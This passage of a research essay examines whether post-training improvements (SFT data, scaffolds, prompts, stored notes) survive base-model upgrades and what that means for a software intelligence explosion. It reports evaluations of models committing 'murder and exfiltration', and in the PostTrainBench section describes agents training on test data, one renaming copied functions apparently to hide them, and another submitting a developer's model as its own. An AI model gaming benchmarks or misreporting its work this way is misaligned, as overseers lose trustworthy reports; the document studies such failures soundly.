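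An old model's outputs can also reach its successor through pretraining data. Guo and colleagues found many answers by OpenAI models on the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. They had not added these answers deliberately, and filtering the SFT data would not have removed them.

### Whether safety behaviour carries over

Training on another model's responses can pass on safe behaviour as well as bad habits. The Claude responses reduced the rates of murder and exfiltration in Qwen3-32B from over 40 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, even though the models came from different companies. De la Fuente and Conmy also cite work by Engels and colleagues that attributes many of the safety properties of Google's Gemini models to pretraining and SFT instead of later reinforcement learning. If that holds for other developers, reused SFT data may be one of the main sources of a successor's safety behaviour.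 However, Engels and Nanda found that filtering the Gemini models' SFT data often failed to remove bad behaviour.

A behaviour seems to generalise better when the training responses state a reason for it than when they only display it. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers to mathematics problems in a box, then gave it other kinds of question. It boxed 10 per cent of its answers. When each training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", where \boxed is a formatting command, the rate rose to 95 per cent. With an unrelated sentence in the same place, the rate was 63 per cent, which they can't explain, so the stated reason accounts for only part of the effect. A developer who keeps old safety examples should still keep the reasoning with them.

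The behaviour may not survive later training. In the earlier table, training on Qwen's ordinary answers helped when they were mixed in from the start, but brought the rate of murder and exfiltration back up to 41 per cent when they came afterwards. De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same loss when they took two published models that had finished safety training and trained them further on harmless examples. At the worst point, a model that had learned the behaviour only through SFT lost 88 per cent of the improvement, while one that had also trained on documents about the philosophy before SFT lost 39 per cent.

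These results come from a single run for each model, and all the later training was SFT, but they suggest that the order in which a developer reuses old material matters. If the developer adds the old model's safety examples early and then trains on a large stock of harmless traces, the new model could lose much of the safety behaviour while its GPQA scores stay high and don't reveal the loss. Months of reinforcement learning may or may not have the same effect, so the developer needs to test safety again after that stage as well.

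## Reusing scaffolds, prompts and stored notes

A scaffold is the easiest artefact to move to a new model, because a developer can do it by changing the model's name in a line of code, with no training. It is also one of the easiest to outgrow, because many of its parts exist to make up for something an earlier model did badly. Once a new model does that thing well, those parts still use time and tokens but no longer improve the result.

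### Anthropic's coding harness

In 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a scaffold for building complete applications over several hours without human help. The scaffold changed with three successive models.

The first version of the scaffold used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety". Compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier conversation and carries on, wasn't enough to prevent this, so they had the scaffold clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover. These context resets were essential for Sonnet 4.5, although they added complexity, tokens and delay. Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as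 one continuous session with compaction.

The version for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through it in a browser and reported faults. The generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on the criteria for counting the work as finished. For a program that makes retro video games, the planner specified 16 features in ten sprints, and the third sprint had 27 criteria.

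When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The engineer kept the planner because without it, the generator started building before it had worked out a specification, and the application had fewer features.

The evaluator's usefulness depended on how hard the task was for the model. Opus 4.5 was often near the limit of what it could do alone, and the evaluator caught faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more without help, so on many tasks the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead", and the engineer moved it from every sprint to the end. It still helped on harder tasks. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

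This is one developer's report on a few runs, which the engineer judged largely by using the finished applications. The two models also built different programs in the published examples. The newer models managed without resets and sprints, so they seem to already have the gains those parts provided, but there are no scores with and without each part to confirm this.

Keeping a scaffold part that the model no longer needs makes every run cost more. On the game program, the full scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. That was worth paying with Opus 4.5, because the single agent's game didn't respond to the player at all. Finding out which parts are still worth paying for takes work. The engineer first cut the scaffold back radically, lost performance and couldn't tell which parts had mattered, then started again by removing one at a time. The run that built the music program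 took about four hours and cost about $124. At that price, testing the removal of four parts on ten tasks each would cost about $5,000. That is little compared with the cost of a training run, but the tests have to be repeated for each new model.

### Which parts last

A scaffold has roughly three kinds of parts. Some give the model access to things outside it, such as tools, files, permissions and a sandbox (an isolated computer where its code runs). Others compensate for a weakness in the model, as context resets did. The rest hold knowledge of a task, such as a company's rules for refunds.

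The parts of a scaffold that provide access last longest, because even a well-trained model needs software to open a file. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 per cent in late 2024 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, with only a command line and a text editor. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, still builds on those two tools. A newer model can also make better use of the same set-up. On BrowseComp, a web research test, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 84 per cent with the same set-up.

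Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates the session record, the loop that calls the model, and the sandbox, so that engineers can replace one without disturbing the others. The loop calls every tool or sandbox the same way, by sending a name and an input and receiving text. The engineers expect to keep these interfaces but keep changing how the loop manages the model's context.

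The access an agent is given can still depend on assumptions about the model. Anthropic originally gave each agent a single sandbox, partly because earlier models couldn't keep track of several, but having only one later became a limitation. Giving an agent a password with narrow powers also assumes that it can't do much harm with them, so the service keeps passwords where the agent's code can't reach them. Permissions need to last even if a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, because a user may still want to approve an action that is hard to reverse.

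Feedback from outside the model also seems to stay useful when the base model changes. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) tested five frontier models on writing fuzz harnesses, which are programs that feed unusual inputs to software to find bugs. Each model wrote harnesses with and without a loop that builds the program and lets the model fix the errors. The loop raised the share of productive harnesses for every model, by 6 to 14 percentage points, and for Opus 4.6 the share rose from 67 to 76 per cent.

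Parts that compensate for a model's weakness are the least durable, but a stronger model doesn't always make them unnecessary. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold outscored GPT-5.4 without one on all four tests. A developer who moved from the small model to the large one and discarded the scaffold would have lost accuracy on every test.

Stored knowledge stays useful until a new model has learned the same thing from another source. Anthropic's engineer had to add instructions on how to build AI agents into applications, because the subject was too recent for Claude's training data to cover well. A later model may not need them. Notes about a company's private rules should stay useful for longer, because those rules are unlikely to appear in public training data.

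Scripts and skills (instructions for particular kinds of work) can account for much of a scaffold's benefit. *Harness^2* (2026) improved a scaffold for Gemini 3.5 Flash and raised the model's average score on code, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the prompts lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Removing the skills lowered the score on web tasks by 6.9 points, and removing the scripts lowered the score on office tasks by 7.4.

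### Rules that another model wrote

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's notes. Agents served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks, each counted as solved if the bank's database ended in the correct state. Every agent could search the bank's policies, which filled about 700 documents.

After each conversation, the agent stored a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it had failed, it first saw the correct sequence of actions. Each agent attempted every task four times with a fresh simulated conversation, so a rule from the first attempt could help on the second. The models' weights never changed. Tablan and colleagues then froze each model's finished set of rules and gave it to the other model. These are the percentages of successful attempts:

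| Model | No notes | Own notes, all four attempts | Own notes, fourth attempt | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 31.4 |

Mistral and Sonnet each benefited from the other's notes. The fourth attempt is the fairer comparison, because an agent that writes its own notes starts with none. On that attempt, Sonnet's notes gave Mistral about 130 per cent of the gain it got from its own notes, and Mistral's notes gave Sonnet about 27 per cent. Sonnet also gained more from its own notes than Mistral did from its own, so this kind of knowledge was still useful to the stronger model.

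The two directions differ mainly in the number of transferable tasks. While building its own notes, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, whereas Mistral solved only seven that Sonnet never solved without notes. Tablan and colleagues report a conversion rate of about 31 per cent on these tasks in both directions, equivalent to about 61 of 196 attempts for Mistral and 9 of 28 for Sonnet. With only seven tasks, the 95 per cent interval for Sonnet runs from 5 to 63 per cent, so the similarity between the rates may be a coincidence. Both rates are probably a little high, because a model that failed a task four times without notes might have solved it on a fifth attempt without them.

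The test used the same tasks that had produced the rules, so it doesn't show whether the rules would help with new kinds of request. Each condition ran only once, and all three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. They also cite an earlier project, MemCollab, in which an agent could do worse with another model's notes than with none. Those notes recorded the other model's habits along with facts about the task. The test allowed only short rules about what to do in a given situation, which may have kept such habits out.

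### Scaffolds discovered automatically

A developer can also have a model search for a better scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a coding agent with a command line and a simple file editor. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a collection examined its own failures and changed its own code. The new version joined the collection if it could still edit code. One run took about two weeks. The improvements included viewing a file by line, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

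They then ran the starting scaffold and the best discovered one on other models:

| Test | Model | Starting scaffold | Discovered scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | +10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | +40.5 |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | +16.5 |
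| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | +1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | +1.2 |

The gain on SWE-bench carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and grew. But the starting scaffold was weak. Anthropic had already reached 49 per cent on a larger set of the same kind of task, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two similar tools. Much of what the search found may therefore have been a good file editor, which would help almost any model.

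The Claude models seem to make the Polyglot gain redundant, because both scored higher with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did with the discovered one. But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the search with Claude, and doing so might have found improvements that suit it. They take the small increases as evidence that the scaffold generalises, but little more than one point is weak evidence for that.

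Other developers report more consistent transfer. *MemoHarness* (2026) searched for a scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 8.4 points. The same scaffold improved six other models by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) searched with GPT-5.4 and reports gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points on other base models, with larger gains outside the GPT family. Scaffolds can also transfer to a weaker model. A scaffold that *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a test for general assistants from 30.0 to 35.6 per cent, while scaffolds from two other methods added at most 1.4 points.

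A stricter test gave much worse results. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*VERSE*, 2026) used separate tasks to search for scaffolds, select them and test them. They took ten scaffolds that several methods had found for a small model. Most of these had added 2 to 4 points on software repair tasks. When they ran the scaffolds unchanged on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2, the average gain was close to zero. On DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the simple starting scaffold.

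Wang and colleagues then continued the search on the new models for two rounds. The table follows two of the ten scaffolds, from a method called HarnessX with and without tools for testing each change before adopting it:

| Model | Starting scaffold | HarnessX, unchanged | After two more rounds | HarnessX with testing tools, unchanged | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13.9 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
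| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.1 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 |

The plain HarnessX scaffold at first lowered the score on DeepSeek, but two more rounds raised it above the starting scaffold's score, so the original gain had been lost rather than subsumed. Searches from scratch reached at most 17.9 on Qwen and 24.4 on DeepSeek after two rounds. An old scaffold can therefore be a useful starting point even when it doesn't help immediately, as was true of some old weight differences. The comparison is uneven because the searches from scratch used different optimisers and the original searches had run for six rounds.

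The HarnessX scaffold with testing tools raised Qwen's score by 7.1 points without any further search, almost twice its gain on the small model. Wang and colleagues traced this to an editor tool. With the starting scaffold, Qwen put the text of every file change inside a shell command, where a quoting error can make the whole command fail. The editor tool takes the text separately. Qwen's earlier attempts at all eight newly solved tasks had failed because of quoting. On Terminal-Bench, where quoting wasn't a problem in the same way, no scaffold produced a similar jump. Wang and colleagues suggest that fixes transfer when they address common difficulties with tools rather than one model's quirks.

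Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict *Agentic Harness Engineering*. When they ran their own version of its method with the small model, the resulting scaffold scored below the starting one on both new models in the software repair test. They list the original method among those that search and report results on the same benchmark. A scaffold developed that way can store knowledge about the benchmark's tasks, which would help any model on those tasks but not on new ones. This could explain much of the disagreement, although the models and starting scaffolds also differed.

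Post-training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a model and developed its scaffold together. In a plain scaffold from another team, the model solved 34.7 per cent of a set of software repair tasks before training and only 24.7 per cent after SFT. The SFT version solved 35.0 per cent in the scaffold developed alongside it. A poor score after an upgrade may therefore come from a mismatch between the new model and the old scaffold, so it is weak evidence about either alone. Some developers try to prevent such mismatches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares one unchanged model in eight configurations from six families of scaffold and claims that its abilities hold up across them.

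### Prompts optimised for one model

Automatically optimised prompts transfer less reliably than the better scaffolds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested each model with system prompts optimised for other models, on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent on average. The paper attributes the drop to prompts that correct mistakes specific to the model they were optimised for.

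*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 pairings of a prompt with a model other than its own on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In one pairing, the prompt moved from a weaker model to a stronger one, as in a normal upgrade, and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and occasionally did worse than the original prompts.

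Whether an optimised prompt helps another model may depend on what the prompt contains. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts with Qwen3.5-9B for separating overlapping conversations in one chat, then tried them on Gemma-4-12B. A version with detailed rules, examples and a decision procedure beat the original prompt on Gemma in every setting but one, where it tied. Another version, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse than the original on Gemma in most settings.

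Few of these comparisons can distinguish a subsumed gain from a lost one, because that also requires measuring the gain from a prompt optimised for the new model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports this gain for prompts meant to make a model's writing more varied. On Qwen3-1.7B, prompts found with models from two other families, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, produced 64 to 67 per cent of the diversity gain from prompts found with Qwen itself, and 79 to 83 per cent of the novelty gain.

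## Whether reusable improvements add up to lasting software progress

A developer that changes base models can usually keep some of its earlier post-training in one form or another. But a software intelligence explosion would need much more, because improvements would have to build up over many generations, faster than new base models made them useless.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how software could improve itself on fixed hardware. They count nearly everything except the hardware as software, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and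 a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite progress after eight months, which in practice means that progress has reached some limit. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

Progress speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Some of their evidence comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI's median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

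In this model, a paper never stops counting. That is reasonable for pretraining methods, because a developer can train every later base model with the best methods found so far. It is less obvious for post-training, which starts again with each new base. Eth and Davidson's estimate of how fast language models have become cheaper to train leaves post-training out, although they expect it to add substantial gains. Someone who wants to include it has to argue that:

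1. AI systems can improve models after pretraining.
2. Those improvements persist on the next base model, or developers can cheaply reapply them.
3. Reapplying them gets cheaper as AI systems do more of the work.
4. The improvements therefore compound, because a better model is also better at improving its successor.

### AI systems that post-train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent got a small base model, one test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The researchers used all 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests, and compared the results with the official instruction-tuned versions of the same four models.

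Two later papers, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *TrainExplorer* (2026), report results for newer agents. *TrainExplorer* also introduces its own agent system, built on the GLM-5.2 model. The last column below shows the recovered share, calculated with the official versions as the redone work.

| Post-training by | Weighted average score | Share of the official gain |
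|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 100% |

(The benchmark's developers hardened it against cheating in July 2026, so comparisons between early and late scores are approximate.)

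Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so agents went from almost no gain to well over half of the official gain in roughly a year. But much of the early gain came from correcting the format of answers. The base models often produced the right answer in the wrong form, and a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise their average score to 18.1. Measured from that score, Opus 4.6 closed 15 per cent of the gap to the official models, and TrainExplorer closed 63 per cent. Rank and colleagues expected scores up to about 30 to be fairly easy to reach, and further progress to require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

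The agents also had an easier goal than the official developers, because each of their models had to do well on only one test. TrainExplorer's models scored 92.0 on function calling, above the official 85.0, but only 11.4 on competition mathematics, below the official 29.2. A developer could not release 28 specialized models as one assistant. The agents in the original study relied almost entirely on SFT. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, so the scores provide little evidence about whether an agent could redo months of reinforcement learning.

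Some apparent improvements were fake. Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, was also flagged most often for training on test material, in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case it renamed copied functions, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train a Qwen base model and submitted Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version instead. A developer that counted such results as progress would find nothing to carry over to the next base model.

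The skill of post-training can itself be saved and reused as training data. Gao and colleagues built 281 post-training tasks from published research, had frontier models attempt them, and kept 324 successful sessions. Fine-tuning on these records raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1 to 29.9, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 7.7 to 16.5. The same records helped two different models, so they would probably help a successor too. But Gao and colleagues point out that neither trained model went on to train an improved version of itself. Keeping only successful sessions also left few examples of what the frontier models could not do well. Few attempts at difficult mathematics produced a measurable improvement, so most were removed, and the larger trained model stayed weak at improving other models' competition mathematics.

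### A simple model of gains and losses

Suppose a developer has a stock of post-training improvements, and that a share d of it is lost each time the base model changes. Then:

next stock = (1 − d) × stock + new work

This illustration uses invented units because real gains differ in kind and don't simply add up. But it shows that the effect of losses depends on where the new work comes from.

If new work comes from outside the loop, for example from a growing staff of human researchers, it may grow at a rate g per generation whatever the size of the stock. The stock then settles at:

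stock = new work ÷ (g + d)

With new work growing by 50 per cent per generation, this gives:

| Share lost per generation | Stock, as a multiple of new work | Generations behind a developer that loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 2.7 |

In every row, the stock grows by 50 per cent per generation. A developer that loses everything at each upgrade ends up with a third of the stock of one that keeps everything. That puts it less than three generations behind, and the delay doesn't grow. AI companies are in roughly this position while people still direct most of the work, which explains how post-training could improve quickly for years even if little of it carried over.

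If AI systems do all the work, new work depends on how good they already are. If new work equals a times the stock, and a share d of the stock is lost each generation, the stock grows by a − d per generation, so it grows only if a exceeds d. With a at 30 per cent, a 10 per cent loss leaves growth of 20 per cent, a 30 per cent loss stops growth, and a 50 per cent loss shrinks the stock. Losses that would delay a human-led developer by a couple of generations could stop a self-sustaining loop.

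Between these two cases, people and AI systems both contribute. If AI's share of the work isn't enough to sustain growth alone, the stock settles at outside work ÷ (g + d − a). With g at 10 per cent and d at 30 per cent, raising a from zero to 20 per cent doubles the stock, from 2.5 to 5 times the outside work. AI research would then look very productive, but long-run growth would still depend on people and budgets.

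A developer can also spend some of its effort restoring lost gains. If it loses a fraction d of its stock, and restoring each gain takes a fraction c of the original work, then restoring everything makes the effective loss d × c. A developer that loses half its stock but can restore that half with a fifth of the original work has an effective loss of only 10 per cent. Gains that are easy to reapply can therefore support the argument as well as gains that persist.

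The earlier results don't give a single value for d. Adding Llama 3.0's weight changes to Llama 3.1 kept most of the gain on several tests, but the same method can fail completely between distant models. Subsumed gains also complicate the estimate. They drop out of the stock even though the developer's product is no worse, and adding the old gain to the new base's improvement counts the same ability twice.

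This problem affects the older evidence that post-training can match the effect of a lot of extra training compute. Eth and Davidson summarise a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues of improvements that don't require expensive retraining. In a particular domain, individual techniques such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning often matched the effect of training with more than five times as much compute, and occasionally about a hundred times. These figures support the claim that models can improve a great deal after pretraining, but they describe what each technique added to the models of its time. For example, asking a model to think step by step used to help, but models trained to reason before answering now do it unprompted. Multiplying the old factors together across generations would therefore greatly overstate progress.

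### Keeping the same base model for longer

A developer can avoid the loss by keeping the same base model. Suppose each round of post-training adds 20 per cent of the initial stock of improvements, and each change of base destroys 30 per cent of the initial stock. Changing the base every round then shrinks the stock by 10 per cent of its initial size each round, while changing it every third round lets the stock grow by 30 per cent over the three rounds. Between changes, however, the developer goes without whatever a better base would have brought.

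Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI did something like this, using GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They say that for 18 months, all of the improvement in these flagship models came from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. They give no source for these claims. They attribute the reliance on post-training to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed. If so, OpenAI kept the same base model more out of necessity than as a strategy.

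If the claim is true, it is strong evidence that post-training can keep improving one base model for a long time, but weaker evidence for lasting software progress. OpenAI greatly increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to work with a fixed amount of hardware. People also did the research, with some AI assistance.

The base model may have changed too. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI refreshes its models' knowledge through midtraining, and guess that it uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens, compared with the 1 trillion Meta used for a coding model. That would be about as much text as Olmo 3's entire pretraining, or more. A model trained that much further is in effect a new, closely related base model, so OpenAI may have kept its earlier gains through several upgrades, or redone much of the post-training after each one.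 It is unclear which happened without information about what OpenAI reused.

### What gets cheaper when AI does the work

Rank and colleagues' costs suggest that the labour of post-training a small model is already cheap. GPU time for all 28 combinations cost at most about $840. Claude Opus 4.6 added $600 to $750 in usage charges, apparently for the whole set, bringing the total to a little over $50 per combination. GPT-5.2 scored nearly as well (21.4 against 23.2) for less than $35 in usage charges. If it had used all ten hours every time, GPU time would have made up 96 per cent of its total cost.

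Cheaper labour can reduce the cost only so far, because AI agents can replace the people who choose data and debug training scripts, but the training run still needs GPUs. If computing made up half the original cost, cheaper labour alone can't bring c below 0.5. The estimates discussed earlier put computing at more than half of the combined cost for reinforcement learning tasks.

On the other hand, the final training run often uses only a small share of the computing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research finding that most research and development computing goes to experiments and generating data. A developer that reuses a recipe and its data can skip many of those experiments, so c could be well below a half even with expensive GPUs. The size of c depends on how much of the search the developer has to repeat for the new base model, and Olmo's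 developers had to search for settings again.

PostTrainBench doesn't measure this, because its agents start from nothing with each base model. TrainExplorer has some of what's needed. It stores working code and lessons from earlier experiments, and changes one component at a time to tell which change helped. It reuses the code and lessons within a search for the best way to train one model. A direct test of the third step would give an agent its records from the old base model and measure how much less time and computing it needs to reach the same score on the new one.

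Cheap AI labour also can't reapply a gain if the necessary data don't exist. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills learned from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down. He expects that recording it would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would together add several years to an intelligence explosion.

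Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for frontier developers. He told Transformer that the supply of human experts severely limits this work. To build tasks that train models to resist attacks, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few such people. The shortage matters when developers reuse tasks on a new base model, because a stronger model masters the old tasks and needs harder ones.

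Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought is more optimistic. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that AI companies are unusually well placed to collect data on AI research because they do that research themselves. They can see where their AI systems fail, then have AI spend a long time writing demonstrations, tests and environments that target those weaknesses. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them.

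This answer works well for tasks such as fixing training code, where failures show up quickly. It is less convincing for judging research directions, where results may take months to appear. McIntyre's example also raises a difficulty for it, because attacking a language model is a digital task close to AI research where the shortage of experts is already a problem.

### Davidson's analysis of retraining

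Even if developers could reapply every improvement, retraining would still take time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, estimates how much this would slow software progress. He calls it a rough research note and is tentative about the results.

The first part is a short theoretical argument. In Davidson's median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each round of progress includes retraining, the developer also has to halve the training time to double the pace. It can do that by using one more doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of making the model more capable. The pace then doubles every six doublings of software instead of every five. On Eth and Davidson's measure, this is like lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2, so progress still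 accelerates. In an aggressive case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two, which is a much larger proportional change.

The second part is a toy model in a spreadsheet. It starts when AI has just become able to do all AI research, after a 100-day training run. In the version without retraining, all the computing then goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect at once. In the other version, half goes into research and half into continual retraining. The table gives the months until capabilities become infinite in the model:

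| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With three doublings, retraining extends the time from 5 months to 16. The delay is much longer than in the theoretical argument because the toy model starts with training runs as long as today's, even though software progress is already about ten times faster. In the theoretical argument, runs get shorter all along. Davidson therefore expects a long delay if full automation arrives suddenly and a short one if it arrives gradually. Part of the threefold difference must come from splitting the computing in half rather than from waiting for training runs.

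The version without retraining resembles post-training. Davidson says it suits improvements such as better prompts, better tool use, more efficient inference and perhaps fine-tuning. The version with retraining leaves out post-training gains, which he notes could allow a very fast takeoff without a new base model.

But instant application also assumes that every improvement keeps its full value throughout the process. That is plausible for five months on one base model, but much less plausible if the developer changes the base several times, since scaffolds and prompts often stop being useful after an upgrade. The retraining version makes the same assumption, because it adds each day's training to a running total that begins with the original 100 days, as if the developer were training the same model further and lost nothing. In the stock model's terms, d is zero in both versions. A more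 realistic case would apply some improvements at once, hold others until the next base model, and remove a share of the first kind whenever a new base arrives.

### New methods and the limits of human data

Davidson (2026) considers two ways progress could undermine what earlier training achieved, one of which he calls the "paradigm tax". By the time AI systems match human researchers, they will have learned from millions of human-written pages about today's methods and from environments that people built around today's software. When AI invents a new architecture or programming language, no such material will exist for it. AI systems learn less from a few examples than people do, so they may be worse at using the new method than the one it replaced, and could even fall below human level.

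Developers can make up for models' unfamiliarity with a new method by having AI write a large and varied body of material about it, or by improving how models learn. Either takes work that today's research doesn't require. Avoiding promising methods because they are unfamiliar would also slow progress.

TrainExplorer provides a small piece of evidence that current systems rely on human writing. Before training starts, its planning agent picks methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Without that stage, the system's average score with one base model fell from 37.8 to 32.5. The experiment doesn't show how well the system would work with a method that nobody had written about, but at least some of this help would be missing.

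Davidson's other concern is data quality. Developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work or turning human-built software into training environments. Once models surpass the best experts, AI will have to construct better data from scratch. He expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces solutions better than people could demonstrate.

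Davidson thinks these problems would slow a software intelligence explosion, but he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. His main reason is that they would slow every stage by about the same proportion. In his example, the first stage would have taken 4 months and the second 1 month. If both take 50 per cent longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

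### When a constant handicap stops progress

The stock model can test this reply. For progress to accelerate, AI's contribution has to rise with the stock. Suppose new work is 30 per cent of the stock at the start, and that this percentage grows in proportion to the stock. A handicap that makes all work take 1.5 times as long reduces the starting figure to 20 per cent. If the developer changes its base model on a fixed schedule, the stock grows as follows:

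| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost, no handicap | +30% | +39% | +54% | +84% |
| Nothing lost, handicap | +20% | +24% | +30% | +39% |
| 25% lost each time, no handicap | +5% | +7% | +9% | +11% |
| 25% lost each time, handicap | −5% | −6% | −7% | −8% |

If nothing is lost when the base model changes, Davidson is right that the handicap only delays the acceleration. With a 25 per cent loss, the same handicap turns slow acceleration into decline, because it reduces what AI adds in each generation but not what is lost with each change of base. A constant handicap can therefore push a loop below the break-even point if the loop starts just above it, but not if it starts well above.

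This result depends on the fixed schedule. If slower research also means that base models change less often, additions and losses slow down together, and Davidson's reply holds again. A sensible developer would also keep its old base until it had enough new work to make upgrading worthwhile, so the stock need not shrink. But a developer that has to keep an old base is hardly in an intelligence explosion, unless post-training that base is enough to sustain one.

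The paradigm tax is probably part handicap and part loss. Having to write new training material for each new method is a handicap on new work. But Davidson also expects new ways of organising research to make human-built environments less useful, which reduces the value of the existing stock. A falling loss is a better defence of his view than a constant handicap. Once AI can learn new methods without large amounts of human writing, new paradigms stop devaluing what it knows. In the model, reducing the loss from 25 to 10 per cent would restore growth, provided that people or outside computing kept research going until then.

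Davidson himself thinks a different problem could plausibly block the explosion. Some algorithmic advances only help when developers also train with more computing power. If progress would have been half as fast with computing power held constant, r should be halved from the estimated 1.4 to 0.7, and each doubling of software would then take about 35 per cent longer than the last. Even so, Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year before slowing down.

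*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is even more pessimistic. According to an automatically generated summary, limits on computing reduce returns about threefold, to below 1. With returns below 1, the feedback loop would die out even if every post-training improvement lasted forever.

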